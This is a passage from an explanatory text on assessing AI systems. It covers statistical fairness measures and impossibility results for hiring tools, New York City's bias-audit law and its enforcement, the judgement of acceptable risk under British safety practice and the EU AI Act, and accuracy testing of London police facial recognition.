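Here *s*ₐ and *s*ᵦ are the selection rates of groups A and B, *n*ₐ and *n*ᵦ are the numbers of applicants, and *s* is the overall selection rate, which is 2,850/15,000 or 19 per cent. This gives a *z* of 0.03/0.0068, or about 4.4. Statisticians usually call a difference significant if *z* is at least 1.96, because chance alone would produce a gap that large, in either direction, only one time in 20. Chance would produce a *z* of at least 4.4 only about once in 100,000 times, so the tool almost certainly favours group A even though it passes the guideline.

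Suppose a small firm uses a tool on 75 people and selects 10 of 50 from group A and 3 of 25 from group B. The selection rates are 20 and 12 per cent, so the ratio is 0.60, well below the 0.80 needed to pass. But *z* is only about 0.9, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large nearly 40 per cent of the time. If the firm had selected one more person from group B, the ratio would have been 0.80 and the tool would have passed.

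Under the 1978 federal guidelines, a smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers. An assessor who reports only "0.85, pass" or "0.60, fail" therefore leaves out these conditions.

### Why the measures conflict

Selection rates also don't measure whether the tool picked the right people. Suppose 2,500 of the retailer's applicants in group A and 1,000 in group B could do the job well, and the tool selects 1,750 of those in group A and 700 of those in group B.

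| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Qualified applicants | 2,500 | 1,000 |
| Selected | 2,000 | 850 |
| Selected and qualified | 1,750 | 700 |
| Share of all applicants selected | 20% | 17% |
| Share of qualified applicants selected | 70% | 70% |
| Share of unqualified applicants selected | 3.3% | 3.8% |
| Share of those selected who are qualified | 87.5% | 82.4% |

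A qualified applicant from either group has the same 70 per cent chance of being selected, which seems fair. But a store manager who meets only the people selected will find that those from group B are less often qualified, and may start to distrust every hire from that group.

The developer could close that gap by having the tool reject 50 of the 150 unqualified people it selected from group B. Then 700 of the 800 people selected from group B, or 87.5 per cent, would be qualified, the same as in group A. But group B's selection rate would fall to 16 per cent and its impact ratio to 0.80. Unqualified applicants from group A would also be more likely to be selected than those from group B (3.3 per cent compared with 2.5 per cent).

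Different adjustments would not avoid the problem. In 2017 the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed that the error rates and the share of correct selections are tied together by how common the outcome is in each group. In hiring terms, the relationship is

*f* = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *v*)/*v*] × *t*

where *p* is the share of applicants who are qualified, *t* the share of qualified applicants selected, *v* the share of those selected who are qualified, and *f* the share of unqualified applicants selected. In group A, *p* is 25 per cent, so *p*/(1 − *p*) is one third. In group B, *p* is 20 per cent and the fraction is one quarter. If *t* and *v* are the same in both groups, *f* has to be a third higher in group A, which is exactly the gap between 3.3 and 2.5 per cent. Apart from a tool that selects nobody qualified, the only escapes are groups with equal shares of qualified people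 and a tool that never selects an unqualified one.

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for tools that give scores, in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They considered three conditions. The first is calibration, which means that 60 per cent of the people in each group who score 0.6 turn out to be qualified, and likewise for every other score. The second is that qualified people have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that unqualified people have the same average score in both groups.

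Call the average score of qualified people *y* and that of unqualified people *x*. Calibration means that the scores in a group add up to its number of qualified people, since 100 people who each score 0.6 include 60 who are qualified. Averaged over all the applicants in a group, this gives

*py* + (1 − *p*)*x* = *p*, and so *x* = (1 − *y*) × *p*/(1 − *p*).

For group A, *x* must therefore be a third of (1 − *y*), and for group B, a quarter of (1 − *y*). Both can be true only if *y* is 1 and *x* is 0, which means the tool makes no mistakes.

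Even a perfectly accurate tool would select 25 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B, for an impact ratio of 0.80. The retailer's tool has a higher ratio, 0.85, because its mistaken selections favour group B. A higher impact ratio therefore does not show that a tool is more accurate or treats qualified people better.

### Choosing which gap to accept

The best-known dispute of this kind concerned COMPAS, an American tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, which ProPublica investigated in 2016. ProPublica objected that among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had rated Black people as high-risk far more often than white people. Northpointe, which owned COMPAS, replied that a given score meant much the same chance of reoffending for both groups. A survey of the field, *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019), notes that these two criteria conflict. Both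 sides' figures could be correct, and more data would not have settled which mattered more.

The choice of fairness measure depends partly on whose interests come first. Giving qualified applicants in both groups the same chance of selection protects people who could do the job. Ensuring that the same share of those selected from each group are qualified protects the employer, and also successful candidates from group B whom managers might otherwise distrust. Someone who thinks group B has fewer qualified applicants because of worse schools may care more about equal selection rates, since the other two measures do not correct for that disadvantage.

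Labelling an applicant "qualified" also involves a judgement. Employers seldom know who could have done a job, so developers use a substitute measure. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana et al., 2026) describes how the vendor pymetrics trained each of its models to distinguish at least 50 of a client's current employees from random profiles in its database. Such a model learns to pick out people who resemble current staff. If the retailer has for years underrated or turned away good people from group B, some of the 4,000 "unqualified" applicants in the table are qualified, and the reassuring 70 per cent figure is wrong.

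Calibration can also mislead. The 2019 survey warns that a developer can make a score look calibrated by leaving out information, much as American lenders once judged borrowers by their neighbourhood. An assessor who has only the scores and outcomes could not detect this.

The theorems rule out exact equality on every measure, but a company may be able to keep all the gaps small, and many people would tolerate a gap between 87.5 and 82.4 per cent. A more accurate tool can also narrow several gaps at once. But somebody still has to decide how large a gap is acceptable and which group should bear it, and the developer has no special authority to do so.

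### What a court considers

In an American discrimination case, showing a statistical disparity has traditionally been only the first of three steps (Knappenberger, 2026, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*). The applicant first had to show that a specific practice caused a significant disparity. The employer could then answer that the practice served a legitimate business purpose. The applicant could still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative existed.

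If applicants from group B sued the retailer, they could begin with the *z* of 4.4. The retailer might respond by showing that people with high scores sell more or stay longer. The applicants might then show that the tool would predict sales just as well without its questions about gaps in employment, and that dropping them would halve the difference in selection rates. A technical assurer could test both claims by retraining the model without those questions, but would have to be asked to. An auditor who has computed only an impact ratio has evidence for only the first of these three steps.

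European courts rely even less on fixed thresholds. In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell argue that EU judges decide case by case which groups to compare, how large a disparity has to be and whether the justification is good enough. A developer therefore can't program the legal test into a tool. Wachter and colleagues still propose a standard statistic, which compares groups within categories such as the job applied for, to give judges consistent evidence to interpret.

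The American test is in dispute. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's guidelines were unconstitutional because they allowed employers to be held liable for a practice's effects regardless of their likely intent. It said that employers should only have to show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. The EEOC has also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old guidelines on hiring for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. These are probably the guidelines that contain the four-fifths figure. The Justice Department's opinion does not bind the courts, and applicants can still sue under the Civil Rights Act of 1964, but the dispute makes it harder to say what legally follows from the retailer's ratio of 0.85.

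### New York City's bias audit

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), in effect since July 2023, is built around the impact ratio. Employers may use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has examined them for bias within the past year. Employers must also post a summary of the results on their websites and tell candidates that they use these tools.

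If the tool selects people, the auditor computes the selection rate and impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two, such as Hispanic women. If the tool scores people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample instead of the selection rate. The auditor may omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, and must report how many people were left out of the calculation because their sex or race is unknown.

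Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. Under it, an employer could publish a ratio of 0.30 and go on using the tool, although other discrimination law would still apply. The idea, as Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) explain in *Null Compliance*, is that job seekers would make informed choices and publicity would encourage employers and vendors to use fairer tools. This avoids treating a rule of thumb as a test of fairness. But if a vendor says its tool "passed" a Local Law 144 audit, the pass mark did not come from that law. Gerchick and colleagues found one auditor that said tools had passed various standards, even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool on anything.

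The rules specify how to calculate the ratio but leave many other decisions to the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) lists these as including how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two competent auditors could therefore publish different ratios for the same tool.

### Failures of measurement

Some of the law's problems would remain even if every employer obeyed it. The worst may be that it lets auditors pool data from different jobs and employers. Bommasani and colleagues obtained records of about 4.2 million applications that pymetrics had screened for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Candidates played online games that measured traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks, and a model then recommended some of them. Across all jobs, it recommended 58.3 per cent of applications from white candidates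 and 52.5 per cent of those from Black candidates, a ratio of 0.90, comfortably above the four-fifths threshold.

The results were different when the researchers analysed each position separately. They counted adverse impact only if a ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 10.6 per cent met both conditions, and those positions had received more than a quarter of Black applicants' applications. Without a correction for the false positives that come from testing hundreds of positions, the figure would be 17.6 per cent.

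Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a tool that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses, which could still have equal rates overall when the positions are pooled. They recommend that auditors compute ratios for each position, and note that the city's worked example appears to pool them. Separate ratios rely on smaller samples, which brings back the problem of the firm with 75 applicants. An auditor can report the uncertainty alongside each ratio, but can't recover a hidden disparity from the pooled ratio.

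Missing data is more common still. Gerchick and colleagues collected all the bias audits they could find from the law's first 16 months, 116 audits in 44 reports. In 83 per cent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Such gaps can change the impact ratio substantially. Suppose that another 1,000 people applied to the retailer without stating their group. If they all belonged to group B and the tool rejected them all, group B's selection rate would be 850/6,000, or 14.2 per cent, and its impact ratio would be 0.71. If the tool selected them all, group B would have the highest selection rate, and group A's impact ratio would be 0.65.

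Using this method, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70 per cent of the ratios they could test might be below 0.8. They acknowledge that this is a worst case, because the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest, the figure fell to 28 per cent, which still leaves many published passes in doubt.

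The median is often the wrong cutoff for auditing a scoring tool. If exactly half of each of the retailer's two groups scores above the median, the audit gives a ratio of 1. But if the retailer interviews only the top 750 people, 600 from group A and 150 from group B, the interview rates are 6 and 3 per cent. The ratio that matters to applicants is then 0.50, and the audit would not include it.

Auditors may use test data when there is too little data from real use, and 16 per cent of the reports did so. In some cases the auditor had generated applicants' scores at random, which gives no information about how the tool treats real people. Other audits applied the definition of the ratio inconsistently. No group can have a higher selection rate than the group selected most often, so no ratio should exceed 1, but 54 per cent of audits reported at least one ratio above 1.

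Two employees of the audit firm Eticas.ai, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), ran into such problems when they built software to do the audits. Their paper, *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, reports difficulties with the law's metrics, its data requirements and the reliability of the data.

### Failures of scope

The law requires this calculation only if a tool "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. Under the city's rules, this means that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that bases 60 per cent of its decision on the score is therefore covered, while one that uses the same software but bases 40 per cent of its decision on the score may not be. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and one that expects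 a bad result can reduce the weight of the score to avoid the audit.

Wright and colleagues tried to find out how many employers complied. In late 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes each. After the researchers checked what the students found and wrote to the employers, the counts were as follows.

| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice to candidates |
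|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both. Some employers had posted the same report from a shared vendor, so the 18 audits contained 13 different reports.

An employer without a posted audit may have no hiring tool of this kind, may have decided that its tool is out of scope, may still be looking for an auditor, or may be breaking the law. Outsiders can't tell which, and Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The study therefore doesn't show that about 95 per cent of employers broke the law, or that most had opted out of complying, as the legal news service Law360 reported. The sample also came mostly from firms that hire Cornell graduates,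 so it is a poor guide to warehouses or restaurants.

Of the 386 impact ratios in the 13 published reports, only nine were below 0.8. This could mean that hiring tools in New York are mostly fair, or that employers with poor results didn't publish them. The second explanation fits employers' incentives better. The maximum fine under the law is $1,500 per violation per day, which Wright and colleagues put at no more than $547,500 a year. Publishing a ratio of 0.60 could help an applicant or a federal regulator bring a discrimination case, which can cost the company much more. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53 per cent of the audits they examined. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because an audit can include dozens of ratios and a single low one is enough to put it in the 53 per cent.

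The law also doesn't cover age, disability or pregnancy, although employers have long discriminated on those grounds. And because it compares groups, it can't protect an individual whom the same vendor's software rejects repeatedly, even if every employer involved publishes an impact ratio of 1. In the pymetrics data, 4 per cent of people who applied for ten positions were recommended for none of them, a higher share than independent decisions would have produced.

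### Failures of enforcement

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, but it has mostly waited for complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the system "ineffective" after reviewing its first two years. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75 per cent of the test calls the Comptroller's staff made to the city's 311 helpline never reached the department. The department had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems when they looked at the same companies.

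These 17 are suspected but unproven breaches, and the department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That reply is weak because most complaints are misdirected. One test caller was told to take the complaint to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They work for DCI Consulting Group, which carries out these bias audits and so stands to gain from stricter enforcement, but their account agrees with DLA Piper's on the main findings.

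The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, review audits more carefully and consult the city's technology office, whose help it had barely used. It declined to investigate why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave the department no authority to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller found that it had this authority and rarely used it.

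Local Law 144 was still in force in August 2026, when Cunningham and Witt (2026) reviewed American rules on AI in employment. They compare it with an Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 and, unlike New York's audit requirement, prohibits the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions. The department that enforces the New York law now has a larger budget, a new research and analytics division, and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. In November, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advised companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools. Better-funded inspectors could catch missing audits and careless arithmetic, but the rules would have to change to make a pooled ratio informative or to cover an employer that has lawfully kept its tool out of scope.

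The city's rules take their racial, ethnic and sex categories from a federal form on which large employers report the make-up of their workforce. On 8 December 2026 the EEOC voted to drop this 60-year-old reporting requirement, according to the Associated Press' *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement* (2026). Auditors can keep using the same categories, but the city may have to write them into its own rules.

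## Who decides that a risk is acceptable

The retailer could not calculate how large a gap between two groups of applicants to accept. The same difficulty arises when the harm is physical. Habli (2025), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". By this definition, nobody can call a system safe without first judging which risks are acceptable.

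### What goes into the judgement

Deciding whether a risk is acceptable involves a technical estimate of how likely and how severe the harm would be, a legal duty to reduce the risk or a legal limit on its size, and an ethical view on who may impose what risks on whom. Radiation protection uses all three. A physicist estimates the dose that a power station's staff receive, and the law sets a maximum. In Europe that maximum is generally 20 times higher for workers than for the public, because many people think a paid adult who knows about a danger may run a greater risk than a child who happens to live nearby.

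Whether a risk is acceptable depends on whether the people exposed to it have agreed to it, as well as on its estimated size. Most people would object to a hospital that secretly tested a drug on them, even if the drug was almost harmless, yet many agree to operations that kill one patient in 50.

Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980) argue in *Approaches to Acceptable Risk* that no single number can mark the acceptable level of risk for every activity, because people accept options, each of which comes with some risk. An operation that kills one patient in 50 is a reasonable choice for someone who would otherwise die within a year, but a foolish one if a pill works just as well. Habli similarly thinks an assessor has to ask to whom a risk is acceptable, and "given what else".

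### As low as reasonably practicable

Regulators still need rules they can apply in practice. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, set out its own in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). The document divides risks into three regions and suggests where the boundaries lie for the risk of death.

| Yearly risk of death for one person | How HSE regards it |
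|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 | Unacceptable for workers, apart from fairly exceptional groups |
| Above 1 in 10,000 | Unacceptable for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them "in the wider interest of society" |
| Between those limits and 1 in a million | Tolerable, if the risk is as low as reasonably practicable |
| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable |

The upper limits are not strict. A worker who ran a risk of 1 in 1,000 every year for 40 years would have about a 4 per cent chance of dying from the job. HSE says that the limits "rarely bite", because most industries do much better. In construction, for example, about 1 worker in 21,000 died at work in 1999/2000. HSE also describes the figures as guidelines and applies them only to deaths. Even so, *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, a paper by safety consultants, criticises the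 way industry uses such numbers.

Most decisions therefore fall in the middle region, where the test is reasonable practicability. The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, which the English Court of Appeal decided in 1949. Lord Justice Asquith described a pair of scales, with the risk on one side and the money, time and trouble needed to avert it on the other. The mine owner could omit a precaution only if there was a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. A precaution is therefore still compulsory when the sacrifice only somewhat outweighs the risk.

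HSE's scheme combines three ideas, each of which HSE considers inadequate alone. The upper limit rests on equity, the principle that nobody should have to bear more than a certain risk, however much others gain. Below that limit, utility matters more, and HSE compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it prevents. Utility alone would not limit how much one person could suffer for the benefit of the rest. The third idea is to require the best available technology everywhere, but HSE points out that this would oblige furniture makers to keep their workshops as clean as a medicines factory.

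Very little of this applies directly to a hiring tool. A yearly risk of death means the same thing in a mine and on a railway, but wrongful rejections and losses of privacy have no agreed unit, so there is no figure like 1 in 10,000 to compare them with. The method of weighing a precaution's cost against its benefit is easier to transfer than the limits, because a company can always be asked what a precaution would cost and what it would prevent.

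### "Judged to be acceptable"

The EU's AI Act has no such limits. Its provision on risk management, reproduced online in the European Commission's *Article 9*, requires measures to ensure that the residual risk of a high-risk system "is judged to be acceptable", without specifying who judges it. Since the provider runs the risk management process, it judges first, and for systems that need no outside conformity assessment, it may be the only one to do so before the sale.

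The article requires the provider to eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", control those it cannot eliminate, and inform deployers. The provider must also consider whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups. But the article covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. If a tool is dangerous mainly because hospitals that buy it will dismiss their radiologists, the provider can do little more than warn the hospitals.

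Whether providers may consider cost is less clear. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) examined the drafts while the EU's institutions were still negotiating. The Commission had proposed that providers reduce risks "as far as possible", a phrase already used in medical device law. In 2010 the Commission objected to an international standard that treated the phrase much like HSE's test, and the standard-setters then clarified that "economic considerations" could not count in Europe. The bodies that certify devices complained that nobody now knew when manufacturers could stop reducing risks. Some consultants advised manufacturers to keep weighing costs, but to do so in a separate document.

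That is a good argument for acknowledging that money matters. A provider can nearly always pay for one more test or one more year of data collection, so it has to stop somewhere. An assessor can't criticise a reason that the provider has hidden. Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred the European Parliament's draft, in which a risk had to be "reasonably judged to be acceptable" and the provider had to involve experts and outside stakeholders "when relevant".

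The final text keeps "technically feasible" from that draft, but its paragraph on residual risk does not include "reasonably" or mention the stakeholders. Other paragraphs refer to "appropriate and targeted" measures and an "appropriate balance". *Risk, reasonableness, and residual harm under the EU AI Act* uses proportionality and the British test to interpret the Act's requirement that residual risk be acceptable. This is probably the most workable reading, though no court has yet confirmed it.

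Standards may eventually narrow the provider's discretion. StandICT.eu, a European project on technical standards, describes a planned harmonised standard on AI risk management and calls defining the acceptable residual risk "a key task". Fraser and Bello y Villarino doubt that standards bodies should do this where fundamental rights are concerned, because people from the technology industry dominate them and few members know much about human rights. They also do not trust the "state of the art" as a substitute. In 2023 Google announced that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it was willing to take to keep up with OpenAI. If good practice means whatever the large companies do, such a commercial decision could change the level of risk everyone else has to accept.

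### Acceptable and trustworthy

The Commission presented the Act as a law for trustworthy AI. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023) object in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* that the proposal equated trustworthiness with acceptable risk and left technology experts, mostly the developers' own, to decide which risks were acceptable.

Laux and colleagues distinguish trust from trustworthiness. People trust a system when they are willing to depend on it under uncertainty, and the system is trustworthy if it deserves that trust. Many people may trust a bad system, and a group that officials have mistreated for decades may reasonably distrust a good one. They are mainly concerned with public services, where citizens often can't go elsewhere. If a benefits office truthfully told a claimant that its supplier had judged the risk of a wrong decision acceptable, the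 claimant would still not know whether the office corrects its mistakes or listens to complaints.

They also object to deciding whether a risk is acceptable only once, before the sale, because an institution has to keep earning trust. This criticism is weaker against the Act as adopted, which requires providers to keep managing risks after the sale. *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment of Trust* gives a more favourable reading, in which certification and the CE mark serve as proxies for trustworthiness under the oversight of regulators. People do rely on such proxies, for example when they buy a kettle without inspecting its wiring. But the objection about who makes the judgement still stands, because a mark can't be more reliable than the judgement behind it.

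It is unclear whether any of this will make Europeans trust AI more. Studies find that people who trust the institutions managing a risk tend to find the risk more acceptable, but either attitude could cause the other. Laux and colleagues reviewed the empirical research on trust in public-sector AI, and none of the studies in their sample had participants from the EU.

Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models have even more freedom to choose their own criteria. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), they mostly set capability thresholds, levels of ability (in hacking, for instance) that trigger extra safeguards. Such a threshold indicates that harm is possible, but not how probable it is or how much of it the company would tolerate. Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours is more explicit.

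Some developers instead measure "marginal" risk, the risk a new model adds to a baseline, which may be a competitor's model or their own previous one. If each of ten successive models adds 5 per cent to the risk of the one before, each increase looks small, but the last model is 63 per cent riskier than the original baseline. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a score of 0 per cent for seeking the views of the public or regulators on acceptable risk, because it found no evidence that the developer had asked either.

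### Fifteen fewer missed cases, six more

Suppose a group of hospitals examines 100,000 people a year for a serious disease. In the year before it bought a diagnostic tool, its doctors missed 60 cases. In the first year with the tool, they missed 45. But the tool works badly for one group, which makes up 10,000 of the patients, and missed cases in that group rose from 6 to 12.

| | Patients | Missed before | Missed with the tool | Change |
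|---|---|---|---|---|
| The group | 10,000 | 6 | 12 | +6 |
| Everyone else | 90,000 | 54 | 33 | −21 |
| All patients | 100,000 | 60 | 45 | −15 |

Before the purchase, doctors missed 6 cases per 10,000 patients both in the group and outside it. Now they miss 12 per 10,000 in the group and fewer than 4 per 10,000 outside it.

A technical assurer would first ask how much of this is due to chance. With numbers this small, chance alone would produce a change as large as the one from 6 to 12 about one time in four, and a change as large as the overall one, from 60 to 45, about one time in six. The gap between the group and everyone else is harder to attribute to chance. If the tool served all patients equally well, the group would account for four or five of the 45 missed cases, and chance would give it 12 or more in only about one year in 800. The assurer might then trace the gap to a shortage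 of the group's images in the training data.

The assurer can also look for other options. If the hospitals used the tool for everyone else and kept the old method for the group, and the figures held, they would miss 33 + 6 = 39 cases. That is fewer than 45, and neither group would be worse off than before. An assurer who compared only 60 with 45 would have recommended the tool for everyone.

HSE's limits were not written for medical diagnosis, but applying them shows that whether the tool meets the limit depends on which risk is counted. If one missed case in ten ends in death, the average patient's yearly risk of dying from a missed case falls from 60 in a million to 45. For a member of the group it rises from 60 in a million to 120, which is above the public limit of 1 in 10,000, or 100 in a million. An assessor who counted only the average risk, or only the 60 in a million that the tool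 adds for the group, would find it within the limit. Someone has to choose which of these risks to count, and there is no statistical reason to prefer one.

Reasonable practicability gives a clearer answer if the cost of keeping the old method is known. Keeping it for the group would prevent six missed cases a year and, on the same assumption, 0.6 deaths. In 2001 HSE valued the prevention of one death at about £1 million, which makes the benefit £600,000 a year before counting patients who survive with lasting damage. If the old method costs £300,000 a year, the hospitals should keep it. They should probably also keep it at £900,000, because that is not grossly disproportionate to the benefit, but they could refuse at £20 million.

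A legal assurer can check whether the provider measured results for the group, told the hospitals about them and tried feasible remedies such as collecting more images. Discrimination law may also require the hospitals to justify the disadvantage if the group share an ethnic origin, though it may offer much less to people with an unusual chest shape. Sending patients of one ethnic origin to a different procedure could itself need a justification, even though it would help them. But Article 9 does not specify how many missed cases are too many, or whether 21 fewer elsewhere can make up for six more in the group.

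An ethical assurer has to address that trade-off. Someone who counts every missed case equally will prefer 45 to 60. So would a patient who did not know which group they were in, since the average risk is lower. But patients do know, or could find out, and those in the worse-off group can fairly ask why their risk should double so that other people's can fall. The assurer can establish whether anyone asked them about the trade-off, whether the hospitals already served them badly, and whether there is any reason besides money not to keep the old method.

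Now suppose that the old method is gone for good because the specialists who practised it have retired. The hospitals can only use the tool for everyone or return to their earlier results. Some people will say that it is wrong to make 10,000 patients worse off to benefit the rest. Others will answer that giving up the tool leaves 21 people outside the group with a missed diagnosis that it would have caught, and that nobody asked for their consent either.

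### Experts, patients or parliaments

One answer is to leave such decisions to experts. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whose argument Laux and colleagues discuss, thinks lay people and politicians regularly misjudge costs and benefits when they regulate new technologies. HSE's history gives this view some support. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the British government began to license adventure centres, although deaths at such centres had been rare. An analyst might well have found a way to save more lives with the same effort.

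But people can object to a risk without misjudging its size. In the late 1990s gas killed about 1 person in 1.5 million each year in Britain, which is below the level HSE calls broadly acceptable, and people still demanded action. HSE attributes this to some landlords skipping cheap safety checks and leaving their tenants, often young people, to run the risk. The tenants' complaint was about who saved the money and who faced the danger, and an average death rate doesn't show either.

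Experts know more than patients about how often the tool fails, but that alone doesn't mean they should have more say over whom it may harm. Fischhoff and colleagues considered professional judgement and two more systematic methods, and found none of the three sufficient. One of the systematic methods is formal analysis, such as weighing costs against benefits, which still needs somebody to put a value on each outcome. The other uses the risks that society has tolerated in the past as a guide to what it should accept now. This assumes people agreed to those risks, when they may have had no way to refuse them.

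A second answer is to ask the people who bear the risk. Habli calls acceptability "a complex social notion not a technical one" and wants affected people, or representatives they trust, to have a meaningful part in the decision. Consent is a stronger requirement than participation, and it is sometimes practical. If the old method is still available, the hospitals can tell patients in the group that the old method misses 6 cases in 10,000 and the tool misses 12, and let them choose.

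Once the old method has gone, a rule that everyone must consent would let one patient block the tool, and 15 more cases would be missed each year. Participation avoids the veto but leaves open who speaks for the 10,000. It also takes money and time. Fraser and Bello y Villarino report that civil society groups lack the resources, and often the formal standing, to influence European standards. A hospital can also consult a patients' panel and then ignore it. Even so, a panel may suggest something the experts hadn't considered, for instance that patients in the group would gladly wait two days longer for a second doctor's opinion.

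The remaining candidates are elected politicians. The Commission itself has called deciding what level of risk is acceptable for society "an eminently political responsibility". Britain made one such decision openly, about the oil and chemical plants on Canvey Island in the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and ministers decided that, after improvements, it was just tolerable. HSE later derived from that decision a general criterion that an accident killing 50 or more people at a single major industrial site should not be expected more than once in 5,000 years.

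But 90,000 patients can outvote 10,000, and a majority that gains from a tool may not worry much about the group that loses. Legislators also can't examine every product, so they write "acceptable" into a statute, which returns the decision to a company that wants to sell its product. Both problems are reasons for politicians to decide more of the question in advance rather than leave it to the provider. For instance, they could require that no group have a higher rate of missed cases than before, unless the hospital publishes its reasons and offers the patients concerned any safer method that still exists. Under that rule, a hospital would have to use the option with 39 missed cases or explain to 10,000 people why it had not.

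## One system assessed three ways: live facial recognition in London

Parliament has not yet set rules of this kind for live facial recognition. London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) first used the technology at the Notting Hill Carnival in August 2016, according to the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2019). Since then scientists have tested it, courts have ruled on it and ethicists have judged it. Several of the apparent conflicts between their conclusions arise because the conclusions concern different questions, software or years.

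### From camera to officer

A camera on a van or lamppost films people walking towards it. Software finds each face, turns it into numbers and compares it with every face on a watchlist of people the police are looking for. Each comparison produces a similarity score. If the highest score reaches a threshold, the system alerts an officer, who looks at the two pictures and decides whether to stop the person. If nobody on the list matches, the system deletes the numbers at once.

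*Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) tested the Met's software on still photographs. Identical twins had similarity scores between 0.7 and 0.8 when compared with each other, and the highest score for any other two people was 0.653. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), a log of every deployment, shows a threshold of 0.64 throughout the year and watchlists of about 15,000 to 19,000 images. Lowering the threshold would find more wanted people, but it would also flag more people who are not on the watchlist.

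### The laboratory's test

Mansfield works at the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, which ran the test for the Met and South Wales Police. In summer 2022, 405 hired extras and police cadets mingled with the crowds at five real deployments, four in central London and one in Cardiff. They wore badges with barcodes so NPL knew who had passed the camera and when.

NPL later replayed the video through the software, NEC's NeoFace V4, using a watchlist of about 178,000 custody photographs balanced between men and women and between Asian, Black and white people. It added the test subjects' own photographs to the list when measuring correct matches and left them out when measuring false alerts. Each measurement used about 4,000 walks past the camera. The list was far longer than any the police had used, which made rare errors frequent enough to count. NPL then scaled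 the false-alert rates down proportionally to estimate the rates for a list of 10,000.

| Threshold | Correct matches | False alerts, 178,000 images | Estimate for 10,000 images | People falsely matched (Black / Asian / white) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | None | Below 1 in 25,000 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | Below 1 in 25,000 | 1 / 0 / 0 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | 1 in 7,000 | 4 / 2 / 0 |
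| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 1 in 3,700 | 11 / 4 / 0 |
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 1 in 1,500 | 22 / 8 / 3 |

The headline figures in Mansfield's report are slightly different, 89 per cent and 1 in 6,000, because they come from a second run at 0.60 in which the software accepted poorer views of a face.

At a threshold of 0.56, two thirds of the people falsely matched were Black, although Black people made only 29 per cent of the walks. The imbalance was statistically significant, and Mansfield recommended a threshold of 0.60 or above. The report calls the software "equitable" between ethnic groups and between men and women at those settings. NPL defines a system as equitable if the groups' results do not differ, if the difference is not statistically significant, or if it makes no practical difference.

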